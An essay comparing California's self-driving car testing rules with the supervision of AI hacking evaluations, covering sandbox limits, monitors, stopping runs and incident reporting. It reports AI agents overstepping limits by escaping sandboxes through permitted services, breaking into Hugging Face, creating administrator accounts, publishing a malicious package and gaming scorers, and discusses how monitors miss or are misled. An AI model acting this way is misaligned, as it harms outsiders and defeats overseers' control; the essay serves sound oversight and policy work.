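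A connection test is not enough to verify isolation, because OpenAI's agents broke out through a service they were allowed to use. A tester should list every permitted channel and ask whether the evaluation needs it. For ordinary software, the tester can often copy the necessary packages into the sandbox beforehand and leave out the service. This removes the route that OpenAI's agents used, although an agent then cannot fetch a package that nobody anticipated.

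A cap on simultaneous agents would address both correlated failures and cooperation between agents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though not necessarily all at once. A smaller group would have had fewer chances to find the leaked credentials and fewer agents to exploit them. The calculation used for the blackout also applies here, so a tester whose staff can review 50 alerts an hour should not run enough agents to produce 100. But a cap does little about a single capable agent such as Mythos 5, which published its malicious package without help.

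Two incidents in 2026 suggest that limits on testing hours might help, though their timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face on a Friday and continued over the weekend. The first unsanctioned action in AISI's evaluation came on a Saturday, and its security team noticed on the following Tuesday. A tester could pause its riskiest evaluations on Friday evening, which would delay them by a few days but be less disruptive than most precautions.

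The tester could also use a less selective version of California's emergency zones, disconnecting every agent when an organisation complains and investigating afterwards. A robotaxi company has to move its cars out of a zone with some care, because a car that stops immediately may block the street. Disconnecting an evaluation usually harms only the tester, who loses some data, so there is little reason to exclude only the organisation that complained.

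### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A geofence can be part of the car's own software because the car does not try to defeat it, but a hacking agent may try to work around a barrier. Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish its malicious package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free phone number, tried several ways of getting money to buy one, and finally found an email provider that did not ask for a number. Any of these obstacles would have stopped a system that, like the car, halts at the edge of its permitted area.

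In an evaluation, the barrier around the agent has to be on equipment that the agent cannot log in to or change. The tester also has to assume that the agent will examine any system it is allowed to use. A list of authorised targets is much less useful if one of them has its own connection to the internet.

Harm is also harder to contain online than on a road. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers less than a mile in two minutes, so an emergency official can draw a zone around it. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. Removing the package from PyPI stopped new installations but could not undo the old ones. If an agent has copied credentials or planted code, the danger may remain after the tester shuts the agent down. A two-minute response is much less protective online, so limits that apply before a run deserve more of the regulator's attention.

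People affected by a test may not know that anything has happened. San Francisco learned about stalled cars because residents, bus drivers and firefighters could see them, and the city still believed it was hearing about only a fraction of cases. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Victims who do not know there is anything to report will not call a contact line, so the tester has to look for affected organisations and call them.

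Even a victim that notices an attack may not know whom to call. A robotaxi displays its company's name and a number plate, but Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were behind the attack it saw. Testers could send all their agents' traffic from a published set of addresses, as some researchers who scan the internet already do. This would identify agents that attack directly, but OpenAI's agents launched part of their attack from a program belonging to another company's customer. A single contact point shared by all the developers would be more robust, because the victim would not have to guess which developer to ask.

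Companies that test driverless cars must tell local authorities where and when they will do so. No official has quite the same role for the internet as a fire chief has in a city. An agent with open internet access could affect an organisation in any country, and the tester cannot notify them all beforehand unless it limits how many the agent can reach.

### Consent

Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, argued in 2023 that residents and visitors should not have to keep bearing the risks of the state's decision while the city contested it. The San Francisco City Attorney published his statement with the city's request to pause the expansion. His complaint is reasonable, but requiring every pedestrian's consent would end road testing. The legislature decided on everyone's behalf, and limits on the test partly substitute for the consent that individuals never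 gave. These limits reduce the risk to outsiders and give officials who work for them some power to intervene.

The case for testing without consent is weaker for AI agents than for cars. A car has to share the road with whoever is there, whereas a tester can choose an agent's targets and ask their owners first. A company might well agree in return for a report on its weaknesses. Its permission might not cover everyone affected, because the company may hold its customers' data or rent its servers from someone else. But the company would at least know about the test and could prepare for it.

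Outsiders' consent is harder to arrange when the agent browses freely and picks its own targets, as in AISI's test. The tester can then protect outsiders only by restricting what the agent can do to them.

### Realism and risk

There is no agreement on how much of the real internet an evaluation needs. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds against the risks it creates. The disagreement is difficult because those who favor more access and those who favor less can both claim to be protecting outsiders.

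Supporters of connected tests worry that sealed tests underestimate a model. A human attacker can look up documentation, search for leaked passwords and download tools in seconds. An agent in a sealed network may fail because it lacks one of these resources, and the developer may conclude that the model is less dangerous than it is. If the developer then releases the model with weak safeguards, it could harm far more outsiders than any test would have put at risk. Simulated networks also tend to be simpler than real ones, with fewer people who might be deceived or notice an intruder.

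A model may also act differently when it recognises a simulation than when it believes it is dealing with real people. It could then do well in a sealed test because it spotted the test, or badly because it correctly believed that nobody would get hurt.

The first argument for isolating tests is that public tests expose people to risk without their agreement. This argument is stronger for hacking evaluations than for road tests. A car company drives on public roads to see whether its car avoids hitting people, whereas a hacking evaluation measures whether an agent can break into systems. If the agent breaks into a real outsider's system, the test has caused the harm it was meant to predict. Car companies use crash-test dummies instead of people to study what a collision does to the human body.

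Open internet access can also make a test less accurate. An agent with access may look for the answers or attack the scoring system, as OpenAI's agents did, and its score is then a poor measure of the skill being tested. Sealed tests can understate some abilities, but a more realistic test is not always more accurate, because internet access can inflate scores on others.

The best evidence on the dispute comes from the AISI incident. When Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, Mythos 5 again attacked people, though it had only weak evidence that they were simulated. A sealed test could have revealed much of the problem without involving a real maintainer. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Someone designing a simulation before the incident might not have thought to include an open-source project, a maintainer and a public discussion page,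 the features that made the behaviour visible.

One compromise is to let agents download pages and software but block uploads, messages and new accounts. AISI wanted internet access so that its agents could obtain tools, which does not require contacting strangers. Agents could still send information out by hiding it in the address of a page they request, and they could attack some websites with an ordinary request. OpenAI's software service was supposed to provide this kind of limited access, but agents used it as a message board and then as a way out.

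Copying part of the internet into the sandbox is safer than connecting the agent to the live internet. The copy can include manuals, software packages and old web pages, and the tester can add simulated people for the agent to deal with, but it cannot reproduce live services or the unplanned reactions of real people. A tester who wants a live connection should therefore be able to name the question that cannot be answered with a copy, and should start with systems whose owners have agreed to have them attacked.

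## Supervising a test and stopping it

Even well-chosen limits sometimes fail, so someone has to watch a test and be able to end it. California requires a safety driver in a self-driving car at the start of testing. The agents that reached Hugging Face had no equivalent supervisor because OpenAI's monitors did not cover those evaluations. Anthropic was not monitoring its own evaluation logs in real time either.

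A supervisor must notice a problem, understand what it means, act before it does harm, and have the authority to stop the test. OpenAI did only part of this on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to an evaluation but let the evaluation continue.

### Safety drivers and remote staff

The California DMV explains that a safety driver must monitor the road, the self-driving system, and how the steering and brakes respond. Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of the April 2026 rules, also requires the driver to know the technology's limits and be able to drive safely in any conditions the car is likely to encounter. The DMV issues each driver an individual permit, and the company must immediately remove any driver who stops meeting the requirements.

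Safety drivers in trucks must follow the usual limits on truck drivers' working hours and take part in drug and alcohol testing. The provisions on safety drivers set no similar limit on hours for people who supervise cars, although their attention can lapse too.

The safety driver of a self-driving vehicle can take control when they see danger, without asking anyone at the company. Once the company removes the driver, people elsewhere do some of the driver's work. The rules distinguish remote drivers, who control the vehicle, from remote assistants, who send it guidance.

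| | Safety driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Driver's seat | Outside the driver's seat, usually in another building | Same as a remote driver |
| Task | Watch constantly and take over immediately | Steer, brake or accelerate in real time | Give the vehicle information or a new goal, or alert it that it needs to stop safely |
| Individual DMV permit | Yes | Yes | No |
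| Driving record | Valid licence for three years and few violations | Same as a safety driver | Valid licence |
| Works for | The company, as an employee, contractor or authorised person | The company, on the same terms | The company, on the same terms |

Remote drivers and assistants must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it stopped. The company has to train and certify them for each type of task they handle. It must tell the DMV how it prevents fatigue among remote drivers and how it decides how many assistants need to be available. Before testing without a driver, it must also disclose the average and maximum communication delay between vehicles and remote assistants. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 37 feet during a one-second delay.

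The DMV had proposed individual permits for remote assistants too. It dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants do not drive. It also said that frequent staff turnover would make the permits a burden. The companies' objection is a fair reason not to check assistants' driving records, but an assistant's bad advice can still leave a car in the wrong place. California relies on the company's own training to prevent that.

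### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver stopped watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

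An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was night, but the street was lit. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
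| 5.6 to 1.2 | The system also classified her as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent and relied on the driver to respond |
| About 1 | The driver looked up |
| About 0.2 | The system alerted the driver |
| 0.02 | The driver began to steer left |

*Blind Spot*, a later account of the crash, puts the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 12 feet in that time, so the warning was useless. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

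Uber had designed its system not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. The company had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Safety therefore depended on the driver, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the driver's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to keep them alert. A camera in the car recorded the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars less than five months before the crash, while Cruise used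 two people per car. Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB ruled out the driver's licensing, experience, knowledge of the system, fatigue and impairment as factors in the crash. California's licence and training checks mostly cover these matters, so they probably would not have prevented it.

Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of a self-driving car test before it began, and the NTSB criticised the state for still having none 20 months after Uber's fatal test crash there. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require testers to apply with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and have experts review the plan before issuing a permit. It also asked NHTSA to make companies' safety self-assessments mandatory and to check whether testers adequately monitored their drivers' attention. Arizona later wrote a less demanding approach than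 the NTSB had recommended into statute, and the federal self-assessments are still voluntary.

The NTSB told Uber to finish its safety management system, covering policy, risk management, assurance (checking that precautions work) and promotion (training and communication). Since April 2026, California has required companies to describe a system with the same four parts, even for tests with a driver. This requirement addresses the causes of the Tempe crash better than a licence check does. But California's provisions on safety drivers still do not require a second person in the car or a camera to check that the driver is watching the road.

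### Why people stop watching

The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. A system gets harder to supervise as it improves. If a car needs help once every 1,000 miles and averages 25 miles per hour, its driver waits 40 hours between problems. If it needs help a tenth as often, the driver waits 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

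Norman Mackworth studied this kind of inattention in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). He asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

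*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, reports the experiment closest to a safety driver's job. Volunteers performed two simulated flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the system was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

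These were short laboratory tasks, so the percentages do not apply to supervising a car. But the results suggest that telling a supervisor to concentrate is a weak precaution, and that giving them no other work is a better one. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem.

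### Monitoring an evaluation

People cannot supervise evaluations by reading each run as it happens, because a developer may have thousands to check. An automated monitor has to read the records and alert someone when it finds a problem. That person then responds to alerts instead of watching for rare failures.

Anthropic says that monitoring its evaluation logs in real time and checking every internet connection beforehand would each have helped reveal its problem sooner. It also concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Like Uber with its driver videos, Anthropic seldom examined the evidence it had. It has promised to expand its continuous monitoring and check its outside suppliers more rigorously.

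OpenAI has announced that it now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in every training run and evaluation where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in its more powerful Astra class, the requirement covers any use with tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

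Requiring staff to justify continuing a test is an improvement. On 27 June, they were apparently free to continue because nobody had shown that stopping was necessary. The new rule might still have failed that day. The alert was correct that the agents were probing OpenAI's network, but a responder could have decided that this was normal in a hacking test. OpenAI plans to prevent such misjudgements by listing behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to cross a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

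### How often the monitors are wrong

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and it used what it learned to make the monitors in its review better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system shares those improvements, its success on the July records is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack.

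After the Tempe crash, Uber similarly told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies may be right about the incidents they studied, but it is harder for a system to catch a failure that its designers have not seen.

OpenAI's summary of its changes does not give the monitors' miss rate or false-alarm rate. Because harmful runs are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. If a monitor had caught all six harmful runs among the 141,006 in Anthropic's first search, but had also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real one. At 30 minutes each, staff would have needed about 705 hours to dismiss them. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would have produced only about 14 false alarms.

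Keeping the false-alarm rate low is hard in cybersecurity evaluations, because the agent is supposed to be hacking something. The monitor has to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on somebody else. The list of permitted targets that limits an agent's reach would also help the monitor, since a connection to anything not on the list would be a clear warning.

Testers can measure how often monitors miss problems by staging incidents without telling the staff on duty. This would also give staff more practice with realistic alerts, which the baggage experiment suggests would help. If a monitor caught every one of 100 independent staged incidents, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three. Real attacks could be harder to spot than staged ones, so monitors might miss more of them.

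A model's written reasoning can also fail to reflect its real aims, according to research cited by Fortune (2026), some of it by Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

The summer's incidents give mixed evidence on whether monitors can rely on what a model says. OpenAI found that its agents described their attempts to deceive the automatic scorer very explicitly, and that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. But Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged the evidence that it was dealing with real systems. A monitor that relied on its stated beliefs could have missed the danger, so monitors also need to check what the model does.

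Monitoring is expensive enough to tempt a developer to limit it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new method, which examines a model's internal activity as it processes each piece of text, adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI has made this method mandatory for its most capable training runs. A regulator could make monitoring a condition of testing, so that a developer could not save money by skipping it.

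### Stopping in time

OpenAI's new procedure can take an hour to get from the first warning sign to a decision to pause, and agents can do a lot in that time. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a file designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential settings. It worked three minutes later, and within 29 minutes of the upload, Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board. Even if the upload had triggered an alert, the alert might not have reached staff until after the credentials had spread.

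OpenAI says in its defence that the monitor would have reacted to earlier behaviour. An alert "more than a day" before the breach would probably have protected Hugging Face, but it could still have come too late for the Modal customer. The agents had taken control of that customer's program about 44 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

Checking an action before it happens avoids this delay. OpenAI offers customers a tool in which a second model reviews risky actions and can block them or refer them to a person. OpenAI tested the tool on records from the Hugging Face incident, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI had left the tool off during the evaluation. A tester who worries that such reviews would hide a model's abilities could limit them to actions that affect outsiders, such as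 publishing software, sending messages or using credentials found online.

OpenAI also wants its systems to shut down severe cases automatically, and is building a way to end evaluations if staff do not answer an alert. Automatic stopping suits evaluations better than cars, because a false stop does the tester little harm, while a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber had disabled its system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically.

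After pausing a test, the tester still has to remove what the agents left behind. OpenAI's agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

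OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The company is now developing tools that can halt evaluations by model or by type of test. Before a risky evaluation begins, a developer should have a working tool of this kind and a current list of what is running.

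Restarting a test deserves as much care as stopping it. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in July, agents regained internet access within about a day. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July, before the restart, to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt software service. Anyone approving the restart should have asked who made those attempts and whether the agents could reach the internet another way.

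### A supervisor who works for the developer

California lets the company employ its own safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants. This makes sense because an employee knows the system and can act immediately, whereas an outsider might need hours to understand an alarm. A safety driver also has a strong personal reason to prevent a crash, since the driver is in the car.

An evaluator faces no such danger and may be under pressure to deliver results before a release date. OpenAI has internal bodies that could counter this pressure. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses safeguards and advises management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. These bodies can review the rules and the response to an incident, but they can't replace someone who can end a run within minutes.

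Independence from the developer is not enough either. AISI has no product to sell, but it took three days to notice what its agents were doing to outsiders. It was supervising its own test, so it was not independent of the people who had designed the evaluation.

A practical arrangement would be to have an employee from outside the evaluation team on duty, with the power to stop any run without approval. Restarting the run could then require approval from a second person, who would need evidence that the team had found and fixed the cause of the problem. For the riskiest tests, the second person could come from outside the company, since a restart, unlike an emergency stop, can wait while an outsider studies the evidence.

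## Disengagement reports and what replaced them

Every company with a permit to test self-driving cars in California used to report once a year how many times a safety driver had to take over. Campaigners and commentators divided miles driven by these disengagements to rank the companies. The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026 and now collects narrower figures. No AI law requires developers to report similar statistics about their evaluations, so regulators could still avoid California's mistakes.

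### What the reports contained

Under the old legal definition, as given by the California State Assembly, a disengagement was a deactivation of the self-driving mode "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected", or when safe operation required the safety driver to take over immediately. In a car without a driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Taking over merely to let a bus merge was therefore not a reportable disengagement, but the company decided whether safety had required a takeover.

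Each report covered the 12 months to 30 November. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), it listed a company's test miles and the circumstances and location of each disengagement. The reports left out testing on private tracks, in other states and in simulation, and all driving on a deployment permit. The last omission eventually meant that they missed most of Waymo's driving. All companies together reported about 23 million test miles over roughly the period in which Waymo drove 61.5 million.

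Waymo's early record shows why people found the figures useful. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, calculated that the company's disengagements fell from 0.8 per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.18 in 2017, when it reported 63 in 352,545 miles, or one every 5,596 miles. By the next report, the figure was one every 11,000 miles, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019).

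Total test mileage grew from about 500,000 to more than 2 million in a single year (CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019)). In the year to November 2023, companies drove 9,068,861 test miles, 3,267,792 of them without a driver (The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024)). A year later the total had halved to 4,498,066, and driverless miles had fallen to 552,895 (California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025)). Cruise lost its driverless permits in October 2023, which probably explains part of the drop. In the last reporting year, which ended in November 2025, companies again drove more than 9 million test miles, 4.192 million of them without a driver.

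### Why miles per disengagement misled

The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, but people compared them anyway. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives these figures for 2025:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
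| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

By this measure, Zoox's system was three times as good as Waymo's, although Waymo, not Zoox, had a driverless deployment permit. At Waymo's rate, Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements instead of 20, a gap too large to be due to chance. The figures don't show whether Zoox had a better system, drove on easier roads, or had drivers who were slower to intervene.

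Suppose two companies have equally good systems, each of which mishandles one difficult situation in 1,000. Company A tests on city streets, where a difficult situation arises every mile, and tells its drivers to take over whenever in doubt. Its drivers make four unnecessary takeovers for every necessary one. Company B tests on quiet roads, where a difficult situation arises every 20 miles, and its drivers make one unnecessary takeover for every necessary one.

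| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Difficult situations | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Necessary takeovers | 100 | 5 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 400 | 5 |
| Miles per disengagement | 200 | 10,000 |

Company B looks 50 times better, but its easier roads account for a factor of 20 and its less cautious drivers for the remaining factor of 2.5. Company A has also learned more, since it found 100 real mistakes to fix and Company B found five.

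The statistic can also hide progress. If Company A made its system ten times better but its drivers stayed as wary as before, it would have 10 necessary takeovers and still 400 unnecessary ones, so its score would rise only from 200 miles to 244. It could raise the score much faster by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which a regulator should not want to encourage.

### Critics and defenders

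The companies disliked the reports. The law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* describes their complaints as an annual tradition. Waymo said in 2020 that the disengagement measure gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities, and Cruise's Kyle Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, according to Claims Journal (2020). Vogt was not excusing a bad year, since Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134%, though companies do have an interest in discrediting unflattering statistics.

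Vogt also criticized the count in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, saying that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users or out of caution, and that the reports were pushing companies to test in easier places. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* agrees that drivers often took over when nothing was really wrong, and adds that companies classified takeovers differently. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* reports criticism that the definition of a disengagement left companies room to withhold events.

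Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because they reward the wrong behaviour. In remarks that appear in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, he said he could look good by registering in California and never testing there. He could look even better by driving many easy freeway miles in the state while doing his real testing elsewhere.

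The main defence of disengagement reports was that nothing better existed. The Robot Report accepted that their accuracy was always in question because companies reported their own numbers, but considered the reports the best information available without a standard way to evaluate a self-driving car. The reports also improved, and those from 2020 were the first in which the DMV disclosed where each disengagement happened and whether the driver or the system had initiated it. The DMV enforced the duty to file as well, and in February 2021 it suspended the permit of one company that had tested on public roads without submitting a report.

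Some people outside the industry wanted more of this information. San Francisco's transport agency welcomed a draft rule that would have made the reports monthly (SFMTA, 2024). CalBike's *Comments on Draft Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2024) shows that cyclists valued the chance to learn whether encounters with bicycles had led to disengagements.

The defenders were right that most of what the reports contained was useful. Without them, nobody outside the companies could have known how much testing took place or how much of it was driverless. A change in one company's disengagement rate is also more informative than a ranking of companies. When Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646 in a year, there was good reason to ask the company what had changed, even though it might have been testing on harder roads.

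### The decision to end them

In less than two years, the California DMV went from proposing to expand disengagement reports to abolishing them. Its 2024 draft would have made the reports more frequent. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, doubted that disengagements were a valid measure of safety, and other companies made similar objections to the formal proposal of April 2025. In December 2025, the DMV accepted their argument in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

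The California DMV says in its final explanation that it removed the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had argued that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly in tests with a driver, and that other measures are more closely connected to safety.

The DMV was right to stop publishing a number that easily led to false comparisons. It says the old rule required companies to report every deactivation, including routine ones, but the legal definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If companies were reporting routine deactivations, the DMV could have told them to apply that definition. Instead, it chose a new one that leaves at least as much to the company's judgement.

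### The four replacements

Companies that test must now file monthly reports, even if they have nothing to declare. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, around late August 2026, so there is still too little data to judge the new system by its results.

| Report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, and a person takes over in response | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
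| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing, and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven in self-driving mode on public roads | Testing and deployment |

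Companies must also file crash reports. For immobilisations during deployment, California DMV's *AVIM 2026-001 Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets a quarterly schedule.

The system failure report is the direct successor to the disengagement report. The California DMV requires a company to give the time, place and cause of each failure in language a non-technical person can understand. The company must report a failure even if a simulation suggests the car would not have crashed.

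This change corrects only part of the error in the example. If every necessary takeover counted as a system failure, Company A would report 100 failures and Company B five. Their drivers' caution would no longer affect the result, but Company B would still look 20 times better because it chose easier roads. SFMTA (2025) had asked for mileage by county and large city, which would have allowed fairer comparisons, but the DMV did not adopt the idea.

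It is also unclear what counts as a malfunction. SFMTA said the new term might be worse than "disengagement" because it "appears to be entirely subjective". In the Tempe crash, Uber's system misjudged Elaine Herzberg's path, but it had not broken down in the ordinary sense. If the driver had taken over in time, the old rule would clearly have covered the takeover. Under the new one, a company could argue that its system had worked as designed and merely misjudged a pedestrian. The DMV would have the stronger argument, because the definition includes degraded performance and the form lists other road users' actions as a possible cause. But the company first decides what counts, and the DMV may never hear of the events it leaves out.

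Immobilisation is easier to observe, and the report covers what San Francisco's firefighters would want to know. The company must record how long the car was stuck, how it was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. It must also disclose whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another.

SFMTA warned that companies might not report a car that waits 20 or 30 minutes for remote staff, arguing that it can still continue once they reply. On this narrow reading, Waymo might have reported only about 63 of the 1,593 stops during the December 2025 blackout, the 4% that ended in a manual retrieval. But the form includes an option for cars that remote assistants got moving, which suggests that the DMV intended a broader reading.

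Hard braking is supposed to give early warning of crashes. The Assembly cites a study of crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, which found that 58% were rear-end collisions. Federal investigators also examined whether Cruise's cars caused rear-end collisions by braking inappropriately, and closed the case after Cruise recalled its software. The threshold for hard braking is 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, and the required loss of speed is just under 7 miles per hour. A car that braked at the threshold for half a second would lose only 2.5 metres per second (about 5.6 miles per hour), so it would have to brake slightly harder or longer to count.

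The DMV narrowed the braking rule so that harmless manoeuvres would not mislead the public. SFMTA accepted that sudden braking can reflect either excellent driving or a failure to anticipate danger, but objected to the 35 mph minimum. Apart from freeways, San Francisco has almost no roads with a speed limit that high, so the report will not cover most of the city's streets, where the pedestrians and cyclists are.

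All four counts could have missed the problem that led the DMV to ban Waymo from freeways in November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the cars had driven through construction zones. A car that enters a closed lane without detecting a problem has not stopped, may not brake hard, and has no driver to take over. Routine counts mostly record moments when the system or a person recognised a problem, so they are least informative when neither did.

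### Why counting stopped runs would punish careful developers

An AI regulator might begin with four similar figures for evaluations: confirmed boundary crossings, runs stopped by a monitor, monitor outages and total runs. A boundary crossing means an agent reaches a system, or uses a permitted service, in a way the tester's written limits forbid. A crossing counts as confirmed once a person has checked the record.

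A stopped run is the closest equivalent of a disengagement and has the same flaw. Suppose two developers each do 100,000 runs with the same model, and agents try to attack an outsider in 20 of each developer's runs. The careful developer has a sensitive monitor and reads its logs, while the careless developer's monitor reacts only to blatant attacks, and the developer doesn't look for the ones it missed.

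| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the monitor stops | 19 | 5 |
| Harmless runs the monitor stops | 500 | 10 |
| Total stopped runs | 519 | 15 |
| Attacks that reach outsiders | 1 | 15 |
| Attacks the developer later confirms | 1 | 0 |

The careful developer reports 35 times as many stopped runs, although only one attack got past its monitor and 15 got past the other developer's. If the regulator treated stopped runs as a bad sign, a developer could improve its record by making its monitor less sensitive.

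Confirmed crossings are a closer measure of the harm that matters, but in this example they also make the careless developer look better, because a developer that never searches its records has no crossings to confirm. A rule that penalised every confirmed crossing would have given Anthropic a reason not to search its records in July 2026.

An outsider required to read a random sample of runs could easily miss rare attacks. With 15 successful attacks in 100,000 runs, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one. The outsider would have to read about 18,000 runs for a 95% chance. A program can search every run, and a regulator could require all developers to use the same one, but a search can still miss an incident, as Anthropic's first one did.

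Tests with staged attacks are much less prone to this problem. If an outsider secretly inserted 100 attacks that were as hard to detect as the real ones, the careful developer's monitor would catch about 95 and the careless developer's about 25. A hundred staged runs would therefore show a difference that might not be visible in thousands of real ones. A developer that lowered its monitor's sensitivity would get a worse result, and one that searched its logs more thoroughly would not.

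### Trying the measures on the 2026 incidents

At the end of January 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have reported no confirmed crossings, although an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems that month. It could also have reported no monitor outages, because it had no monitor. Readers would have seen four reassuring numbers and not learned of the break-in.

The regulator should therefore ask for the share of agent activity that had no working monitor, rather than the number of outages. That share should include activity where the monitor failed and activity where the developer never installed one. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have had to report a large unmonitored share before anyone had discovered a break-in. This measure would have given the clearest early warning of all those considered here.

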